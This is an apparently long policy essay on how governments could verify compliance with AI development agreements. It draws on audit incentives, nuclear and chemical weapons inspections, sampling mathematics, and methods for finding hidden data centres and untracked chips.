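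Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, no longer lists it among its companies. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying that the two "have parted ways". Neither the split nor a lawsuit proves the allegations, and none of these accounts reports a finding by a court or official investigator. The AICPA's inquiry into a vendor of compliance services is not a finding either.

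If the leak is genuine, some of the similarity between the reports may still be innocent, because honest SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard wording and companies using the same software may describe their controls in the same way. Identical test results would be much harder to explain. Mondaq suggests that readers should be curious about any set of reports showing no incidents at dozens or hundreds of companies.

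It is also unclear who would have deceived whom, since some customers might have known they were buying a report without an audit, while others might have believed the audit was real. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could themselves be liable. A government would also struggle to tell from such a report whether an audit took place, because a well-written report looks much the same either way.

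Backchecks would catch invented evidence better than a closer reading of the audit report. If an independent team chose one audited company in five and asked for the original logs behind some of the test results, it would soon learn whether anyone had collected them, without having to search the company or suspect it of anything. Other firms do review accounting firms' audit work, but a review of the auditor's files may miss evidence that someone invented before it reached the auditor.

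### Reputation and other ways to pay

One objection is that the hyperscalers buy their audits from well-known firms. Google Cloud uses Ernst & Young, which has thousands of other clients and would lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from one dishonest report. A small pollution auditor in Gujarat had much less to lose. The Delve case, whether or not the allegations are true, is mostly evidence about the cheap, fast end of the market.

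Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think auditors have better incentives in markets with a few large firms, and they found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought higher prices even in Gujarat. But they also point to recent U.S. history, in which large firms with reputations to protect still produced unreliable reports.

In credit ratings, for example, a few agencies dominate the market, and bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

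Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. Other auditors then had reason to be careful, since a single client could ruin them, but Ernst & Young's German firm still approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist.

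Concern for reputation also deters bad audits only if somebody eventually discovers them. Enron and Wirecard ran out of money, which made their losses impossible to hide. A secret training run might never become public in that way, so an auditor that missed it or chose to ignore it could keep its reputation indefinitely.

Governments and clients can change how auditors are paid without changing what the auditors do. Several arrangements have been tried or proposed:

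- **The reader pays.** Investors buy some credit ratings, and brands often pay for audits of their suppliers. The auditor then works for the party that wants to know the truth, although a brand may prefer not to learn too much about a cheap supplier.
- **The client pays in advance.** In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment up front. The client can no longer make the fee depend on the result, but it can still choose another agency next time.
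- **The client must change auditors.** Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported this in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. An auditor that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it.
- **A common pool pays, and someone else assigns the auditor.** This was the system in Gujarat. An AI regulator could charge every large developer a fee and choose the auditors from an accredited list.
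- **The auditor uses its own money.** Transluce is doing this at OpenAI. It makes the auditor dependent on donors instead, and it may be hard to sustain for several years.

The United States has also tried supervising auditors more closely while leaving the client to pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit body that decides which firms can audit listed companies, inspects their work and fines them. The inspections resemble Gujarat's backchecks, but the company still hires the auditor.

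Cost is unlikely to prevent an AI regulator from copying Gujarat's pool. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. An audit of an AI developer would cost far more, but the developer could pay into a pool what it would have paid the auditor.

Finding enough auditors would be harder. More firms wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it needed, so the researchers could assign them at random. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and many have worked for the developers or hope to. Every qualified candidate might have a conflict of interest. A regulator could still forbid the developer from choosing among them, so that none could win the work by being the most lenient.

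### A better-paid auditor inside the firm's scope

These payment arrangements do not determine what the auditor gets to see. In Gujarat, the law already specified which pollutants to measure, a standard form set out what to report, and a factory could not exclude its boiler the way a SOC 2 client can exclude a product. The experiment therefore tested better incentives in a setting where the audited firms did not control the audit's scope.

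The effect of leaving scope with the firm is easier to see if we break an audit into steps:

chance of exposing a violation = chance that it is in scope × chance that the auditor finds it × chance that the auditor reports it

Better pay and backchecks can raise the second and third figures. In Gujarat, auditors reported roughly 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. These percentages cover both finding and reporting. If an AI audit achieved the same improvement but half of all violations were outside its scope, it would expose 43% of all violations instead of about 18%. If nine in ten were outside its scope, the figure would rise only from 3.5% to 8.6%. The Gujarat percentages may not carry over to AI, but however good the auditor's incentives are, an audit can't expose a larger share of violations than the share within its scope.

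The reform could also lower that share, because a company that knows its auditor will report what it finds has more reason to put forbidden work somewhere the auditor can't go. Some factories in the Gujarat experiment may have avoided audits in a similar way. About 30% did not submit an audit in a given year, although some of these were ineligible or had closed. The new rules did not noticeably change that rate, and the researchers suspect that under the old rules the factories that stayed away included especially dirty ones.

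The regulator at least had a list of factories and could ask why a report was missing. It also carried out its own inspections. A body supervising AI audits would need a similar list of data centres, but a company hiding a data centre would keep it off the list.

An honest SOC 2 auditor who did not fear losing the client might reject a scope so narrow that it left out servers sharing staff or a network with the audited ones. Electricity bills, employees' calendars or equipment invoices might also point to work outside that scope. The auditor could publish a list of what the company had refused to show, as Transluce plans to do, but would still have no right to inspect it.

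Illinois's SB 315 fixes the audit's scope in law but lets the developer hire the auditor. Gujarat's old rules did the same, and under them auditors concealed about two-thirds of the violations. A large audit firm would probably do better in Illinois, and the state could test this by having a second team repeat some of the first year's checks.

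## How inspectors search for activity nobody declared

Inspectors who have a complete list of sites can catch violations without visiting all of them. If the list is missing a site, they need other evidence to find it, such as satellite images, sales records, electricity data and accounts from people willing to talk.

### Sampling from a declared list

Suppose a company has declared 200 server halls and is using 10 of them for forbidden training. Inspectors don't know which 10, but they want no more than a 10% chance of missing all of them. If they choose halls at random, the number they need is approximately:

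halls to inspect = N × (1 − b^(1/r))

N is the number of halls on the list, r is the number in violation and b is the accepted chance of missing every violation. If inspectors visit n halls, the chance that they miss any given hall is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they miss all the violating halls is roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. In the example, 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794, so inspectors need to visit 200 × (1 − 0.794) halls, which rounds up to 42.

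The IAEA uses an approximation of this kind. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, an exact calculation gives the same sample size or one smaller by up to three items in every case relevant to safeguards. In this example, the exact calculation gives a sample of 41 items.

Inspectors have to choose r without knowing how many halls are in violation. The IAEA works backwards from the number of items a state would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. AI inspectors could ask how many halls a forbidden project would need. The fewer it needs, the more they have to visit:

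| Halls in violation, out of 200 | Halls to inspect for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 137 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 22 |

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation in the halls they enter. If they recognised only 80% of violations, a sample of 42 halls would miss all 10 violations about 16% of the time. A company could also spread a violation across every hall, so that each was only slightly off and none looked suspicious. The IAEA addresses this problem for nuclear material by adding up the differences between the operator's figures and its own measurements, because many small shortfalls can produce a noticeable total.

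Now suppose the company moves the forbidden work from those 10 halls to a building it never declared. Inspectors who visit all 200 declared halls will find no violations, because they sample only from declared halls.

### Combining outside sources

No single outside source is likely to reveal the building reliably, but several weak ones can add up. If each of three independent sources has a 30% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is:

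1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657, or about 66%

These figures are illustrative, and there is little public evidence for estimating real ones. The calculation also depends heavily on the three sources being independent. If they all repeat the same original tip, they count as only one source, and the chance is still 30%.

Sources can also fail together because the same violator is trying to avoid all of them. Suppose each of three sources has a 50% chance of detecting careless violators and a 10% chance of detecting careful ones, and half of violators are of each type. The average for each source is still 30%, but the chance that at least one detects a violator is about 57%, compared with 66% if the sources failed independently. For careful violators the chance is only 27%, and a government that fears a secret state project should plan for them.

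Dependence between sources of evidence can also help inspectors, because avoiding one source can increase the risk of detection through another. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data centre from satellites may require specialist contractors, whose employees could become whistleblowers or intelligence sources.

More sources also produce more false alarms. If there are 10,000 ordinary buildings in a search area and each source wrongly flags 2% of them, one source gives 200 false leads and three give nearly 600. If inspectors waited until at least two sources agreed, they would have only about 12 false leads, but their chance of finding the real site would fall from 66% to 22%. They would do better to check single leads first in ways that take little effort, such as a closer look at public records, and save visits for the sites that still looked suspicious. They would also need the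 right to make those visits, which the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA in some places.

### A violator who knows the inspection plan

An inspection game is a mathematical model of this problem in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks an operator that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as, ideally, an inspection scheme that leads the operator to obey the rules.

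In a simple version, the operator gains G from a violation that nobody detects and loses L if inspectors catch it. Complying brings neither. If the chance of detection is p, the expected result of a violation is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The expected gain from a violation is zero or less when the chance of detection, p, is at least G/(G + L), where G is the gain if the violation goes undetected and L is the loss if it is detected. Inspectors therefore need a 50% chance of detection if the gain and the loss are equal, 20% if the loss is four times the gain, and 80% if the gain is four times the loss.

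By this formula, the 66% chance of detection from three independent sources would deter an operator unless its gain were more than about 1.9 times its possible loss. The 27% chance of detecting a careful violator would deter one only if the loss were at least 2.7 times the gain. Governments can strengthen deterrence by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty. But the operator acts on its own beliefs about both, and it may doubt that governments would impose the penalty.

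In *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the inspectorate aims to detect violations early as well as with high probability. If a developer finishes training a forbidden model before anyone finds out, it may keep the model even after being penalized. The chance of detection needed to deter it then rises to G/L, the gain divided by the penalty, so if the gain exceeds the penalty, even certain detection will not deter it. Sources that together had a 10% chance of exposing a site each month would expose 72% of sites within a year, but only 19% within the two months that a short training run might take.

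The operator can also choose where to break the rules. In the earlier example, inspectors who sample 42 halls have about a 91% chance of finding a violation in the declared halls, but only a 66% chance of finding one in the hidden building through outside sources. An operator that knows this will use the hidden building. Doubling the sample to 84 halls would raise the chance of detection in the declared halls above 99%, but the chance at the hidden building would still be 66%. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI agreements in general, that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest part of the system.

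The inspectors could even cut their visits to about 21 halls and spend the money saved on searching for undeclared sites. They would then have a 66% chance of detecting cheating in the declared halls, the same as at the hidden building. Stopping the visits altogether would be a mistake, because the operator could then move the work back into the declared halls. Aiming for the same chance in both places assumes that cheating costs the same in each. In practice, a hidden building probably costs more, so inspectors could accept a somewhat lower chance of detection there.

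Ordinary audit sampling does not face this kind of response. Suppose a company should remove former employees' access to its systems within a day, and fails 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 45 randomly chosen departures has about a 90% chance of finding a failure. These failures are accidental, so they do not depend on which departures the auditor samples, and they do not change during the audit.

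Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control because faulty products do not have a strategy. Fraud does involve a strategy, and Avenhaus and colleagues count auditing among the uses of inspection games. An auditor looking for fraud should think like an inspector, but in a SOC 2 examination auditors mostly use samples to test whether people followed a procedure.

### How small a data centre can be and still be found

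Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size a hidden data centre becomes too small to find. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. Inspectors must prevent monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keep new chips from going anywhere else, and find existing chips outside the system, which the paper calls detecting hidden capacity.

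The paper sorts the measures in eight earlier proposals into three groups, with 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored sites, 11 for controlling new chips and 8 for finding hidden chips. It predicts that hidden capacity will be the first of the three problems to become unmanageable as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. It still supports research on the other two, where progress may be easier.

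The table gives their estimates for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding. The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study and are probably too low.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What satellite images show | Similar sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 MW |
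| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses with similar power use |

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Electricity use is more ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to a building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

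Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis. Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the test that used more than 10 MW and missed all four that used less. Four cases are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a program that normally finds 40% of them would still miss four in a row about 13% of the time. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the ones researchers can publish.

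The test used data centres that nobody was trying to hide, so 10,000 may also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively concealing it, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a slightly more optimistic estimate. Its commentary says intelligence services could probably track sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that locating large ones might take days or weeks.

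How much these limits matter depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals are complete agreements. One would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each threshold if each of its chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

| Size of hidden site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
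|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

If the limit were 10^27, a violator would need a site so large that satellites would have a good chance of finding it. The draft agreement proposes a limit of 10^24, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month, and such a site might look like a hospital from above. The agreement would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. According to its commentary, the smallest site that intelligence services could be expected to find is 625 times that size.

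A strict limit therefore covers more dangerous work but is harder to enforce. Governments might still need one, because better algorithms reduce the computing required for a given ability. Research needs even less computing than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

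### Accounting for chips

Inspectors can also search for missing chips instead of secret buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this approach, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many data centres. Ten sites, each small enough for inspectors to overlook, might together do the work of a large one. Chips are also easier to track from the start because very few companies can make them.

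Koopmanschap and Barten list some of those companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If this worked for all new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

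A reliable register of chips would also make sampling useful again. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and someone moves 10,000 of them to a secret building. By the formula for server halls, inspectors who checked about 230 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, even if they did not know the building existed. For the same chance, they would need to check about 2,300 chips if 1,000 had been moved, and about 22,800 if 100 had been moved.

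A missing chip would not prove a violation, because chips are routinely replaced. At the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 4,500 chips in a register of a million would be replaced each year, and inspectors would need disposal records to distinguish these from diverted chips. They might also have to check many more chips to find a suspicious pattern among those missing for ordinary reasons.

No such register exists for the chips already in use, which is the greater difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million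 unexplained.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch has identified buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. If each chip were equivalent to an H100, a million unexplained chips could fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each. Even if 99% of the world's chips were accounted for, about 200,000 would remain, enough for 20 such sites. Most of the unexplained chips probably have ordinary uses, but inspectors could not assume that all of them do.

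Smuggling is another sign of how much an accounting system can miss. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Exporting these chips broke US rules, but the governments of the countries that received them may know where some of them are. A country that joined an agreement could declare its smuggled chips, but it would have to admit having them, and other governments would struggle to check its figure against sales records.

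### What the proposals rely on

Proposals for verifying AI agreements differ in how much they rely on satellites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods, beginning with remote sensing. They considered infrared images particularly promising because chips give off so much heat. They also suggested analysing customs data for unexpected chip imports and asking banks to report unusual purchases. They recommended combining the methods because none was reliable on its own.

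The proposals in the table give more weight to people or to tracking chips:

| Proposal | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Chip tracking | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Likely to be effective for many kinds of rule | Likely to be effective for many kinds of rule | The main method: inspectors count chips and install cameras | A search for secret sites is less reliable than tracking chips |
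| Baker and colleagues | Could verify compliance without other methods, but effectiveness unclear | The same, if staff cannot lie convincingly | Random checks from manufacture to destruction | A supplement, because a violator could evade them |
| The draft agreement on superintelligence | Protections for people who report | Part of intelligence gathering | Moves chips into monitored data centres | Part of the search for sites outside the system |
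| Scher | Among the best methods for finding covert projects | Easy to introduce | Left to other work | Not assessed separately |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | May help where physical signs are weak | The same | Works in principle for any size of site, if it starts at the factory | A first filter for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more |

Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of these five proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The proposals differ partly because they cover different activities. Scher's 2026 proposal concerns secret research, which may need only a few chips, while Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months.

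Relying on whistleblowers is attractive because governments could start immediately. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that an employer could not easily stop its staff from making contact.

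A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for an early version of Gemini, so a comparable project would be difficult to keep secret if its staff disapproved. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems are taking over some of the research that used to require people. Scher thinks that once AI can do most of that research, a secret project will need computing power but few human experts.

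Interviews can reveal a project that nobody wants to report, because people may give inconsistent answers about where they worked or what they did. Scher's options for supporting interviews include research on better lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. But Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

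Satellites are still useful because a government can use them without the other side's permission and in places where it has no informants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on existing lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy and completeness. Satellite images can show that a declared building is larger than its owner reported, or that construction has started somewhere unexpected.

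Nearly all of these sources are weaker against a small project, which has less cooling equipment, uses less power, buys fewer chips and employs fewer people who might talk. The sources would therefore not be independent in the way the 66% calculation assumed, and adding more of them might help less than expected. Tracking chips from the factory is a partial exception, because it does not depend on the size of the building where they end up.

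### Which audit records would help

An audited company could help the search by keeping records that inspectors can compare with another party's. For example, inspectors could check the company's chip inventory against the manufacturer's sales ledger. A falsified inventory would hide missing chips only if the ledger was also wrong.

| Record | How it could help to find undeclared activity | Main limitation |
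|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and deliveries | Show how many chips the company should have, with serial numbers | Miss chips bought through another company |
| Chip inventory and disposal records | Reveal chips that have left the declared sites | Need a physical check |
| Electricity bills and grid connections | Show power use that declared equipment does not explain | Other equipment also uses power |
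| Leases, construction and cooling contracts | Point to buildings missing from the declaration | May be in a subsidiary's name |
| Cloud-rental contracts | Show computing power the company uses but does not own | The provider may not know what the customer runs |
| Payments to suppliers | Reveal purchases that do not appear in other records | Small purchases are hard to notice |

Inspectors can compare the electricity a company pays for with what its declared sites should use. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW, or 7,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If a company's declared sites should use that much but it pays for 8,600 megawatt-hours, the extra 1,400 could run about 1,900 more chips. It could also run an office or a factory, so inspectors would ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion.

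Financial records are most useful for finding large projects. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 10,000 would have cost over $300 million at that price. An outside accountant should notice a payment of that size without a matching asset, but a company could buy 16 chips without attracting much attention. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because a company can forge documents, although forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

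A SOC 2 auditor may see some of these records, particularly the inventory, but normally uses them to test controls on the systems in the audit's scope. An inspector would want purchase records and inventories for the whole company, including its subsidiaries. Auditors at the highest AI Assurance Level would check that the company had accounted for all its computing, so they would have reason to collect most of the records in the table.

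Many other audit records would be of little use in the search. Signed staff handbooks, password rules, security training records and cyberattack response plans describe how a company runs its known systems. They may show that a declared data centre is well managed, but they would not help inspectors find an undeclared one.

Scher considers a stronger signed statement, in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly confirm that the company is not doing forbidden research. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. It might still make an honest employee ask questions before signing, especially if a false statement were a crime, as it is for US executives who certify false financial reports.

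Scher also proposes that companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for inspectors to request. He considers these records weaker evidence than auditors inside the company could gather, but easier for companies to accept. They could help inspectors investigate a lead, for example by showing that several researchers had stopped contributing code at the same time. But if a secret project had its own company, staff and bank accounts, the audited firm's files might contain no sign of it. Inspectors would then have to begin with the records of chip sellers, electricity companies and customs offices.

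## How adversarial treaty verification is in practice

Inspectors who follow a trail from a chip seller or an electricity company to an unknown building still need permission to enter. Some treaties let governments or inspectors demand access, but they have hardly ever done so. Most inspectors spend nearly all their time at sites the host has declared, on terms the host helped to negotiate.

According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a single year, at over 1,400 facilities. That is about ten days per facility, mainly at sites that the states themselves had declared. The OPCW gives chemical plants days of notice before routine visits, and the company may propose the plan for the visit.

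Even in the Cold War, inspectors who deeply distrusted their hosts worked within agreed limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, watching every truck that left the gate in case it carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the treaty had fixed in advance which factories they could watch, and neither team could go to inspect another one that looked suspicious.

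### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a more aggressive kind of visit. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another member's territory, or otherwise under its control, to settle a question about possible non-compliance. In the United States, a company can face such an inspection even if it has never had to declare anything, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The steps below combine the US rules with the Convention's Verification Annex.

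1. **Request.** The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, as NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes. That takes 31 votes within 12 hours, and the council may do it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote.
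2. **Notice.** The OPCW tells the host government at least 12 hours before the team lands. In the United States, the company has the same four hours to consent as before a routine inspection, after which BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.
3. **Perimeter.** The accuser draws a boundary around the site. The host can propose a different one that includes the whole of the first, and if negotiations fail, the host's version stands. Meanwhile the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
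4. **Managed access.** The inspectors and the host negotiate what the team will see. Besides the protections used in routine inspections, the host may let inspectors pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.
5. **Time limit.** The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

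A company used to SOC 2 would find the first three steps very unfamiliar, since a foreign government would have chosen the site. But a violator could still have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. At a chemical plant, the delay may not matter much, because residues linger and somebody would have to drive the stock out past the inspectors. Staff at a data centre could stop a forbidden training run and delete its logs in an afternoon, without moving any chips. An AI treaty that copied these time limits would need a way to preserve the logs from the moment of notice.

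### Why no state has asked for one

Nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Convention. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members had also never requested an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected attacks.

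The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) told members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that its secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One government has to accuse another, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally.

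Under the voting rule, that ally cannot block an inspection alone. Russia supported the Syrian government, for example, but would have needed the votes of 30 other council members to stop an inspection of Syria. But it could retaliate against the accuser elsewhere or veto any Security Council action afterwards. A government might reasonably decide that a successful inspection would achieve too little to be worth the quarrel.

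The accuser takes other risks. Under the US rules, the notice to the company includes appropriate evidence supplied by the requesting state, so a government relying on a spy or an intercepted message might have to reveal part of its case. If the violator used its five days to hide the evidence, the inspectors might find nothing, and the violator could then present that result much like a clean audit report. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection.

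Governments have also found less confrontational ways to send in experts. The OPCW lists special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and says that the drafters of the challenge procedure had a different political environment in mind. The OPCW depends on its members, so it has reason to be diplomatic about this. In November 2026, Britain asked Sudan to investigate allegations of chemical attacks itself and share its findings, according to the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

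States have gone nearly three decades without requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes a first request harder because it would be a diplomatic event. If states had requested inspections every year, another request would be unpleasant but ordinary. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the step "uncharted territory", and the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to establish a precedent.

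Practical problems would slow an inspection, but they hardly explain why no member has requested one. As of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. Another 29 offered visas valid for a year or less, although the treaty requires two years.

The unused right may still deter some violators, though this is hard to test because a deterred violator leaves no evidence. Deterrence depends on both the chance that a government will request an inspection and the chance that the inspection will expose the violation. Suppose an inspection would expose 90% of violations, but governments requested one in only 5% of the cases that deserved it. The chance of detection this way would be 4.5%, and by the inspection-game formula, the penalty would have to be about 21 times the gain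 to deter a violator.

### Three declarations that inspectors doubted

North Korea, Syria and Iran show how inspectors come to doubt a declaration, and what they can do about it when the host resists.

| | What raised the doubt | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Samples that inspectors took at a declared site, then American satellite images | Inspectors never settled it |
| Syria | Inspectors' checks of the declaration; much later, documents and former weapons experts | About 12 years before Syria admitted major omissions; much is still unclear |
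| Iran | Exiles and foreign intelligence, then inspectors' samples | More than 20 years, with several disputes still open |

#### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors then wiped surfaces and collected waste at the country's reprocessing plant in Yongbyon.

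Laboratories can measure the americium-241 in a plutonium sample to work out when it was last purified. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. The Yongbyon samples indicated several reprocessing operations over several years. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared as its product.

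The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared sites nearby that appeared to hold reprocessing waste. In February 1993, Hans Blix, the agency's director, asked for a special inspection of both. After a detailed briefing, the agency's board called the access Blix wanted "essential and urgent", according to Rockwood's account for the Arms Control Association.

North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor and postponed the dispute over its past activities. The special inspection never happened. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

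The North Korean case supports both views of audits. Inspectors at a declared plant found that North Korea's declaration was false because the undeclared work had gone through the same equipment. Iraq's secret enrichment plants, by contrast, were away from its declared sites. An AI company that ran a forbidden model in a declared data centre could leave similar traces for a careful visitor to find. But after finding the false declaration, the inspectors could not force North Korea to allow a special inspection, even though they could request one without an accusation from another state.

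#### Syria, from 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. An inspector who checked only those declarations might have ended the investigation there.

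The OPCW's staff kept Syria's chemical weapons declaration under review because they found gaps and contradictions in it. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) reports that the staff have raised 26 issues since 2014, of which Syria has resolved seven. The others involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the outstanding issues and declare the weapons it still had. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights in the organisation. By December 2024, the OPCW had spent 11 years trying to clarify the declaration (OPCW, 2024).

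That month, Bashar al-Assad's government fell. The new authorities let inspectors visit sites, interview former weapons experts and copy files. The OPCW had information about more than 100 locations that might have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared.

Even with a cooperative government, inspectors could arrive too late. In August 2025, former experts told them about undeclared items at a military base in the Aleppo area. The OPCW asked Syria to safeguard the items in place, but the two sides postponed the visit because Syria could not guarantee the team's security (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors reached the base on January 27, 2026. By then, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

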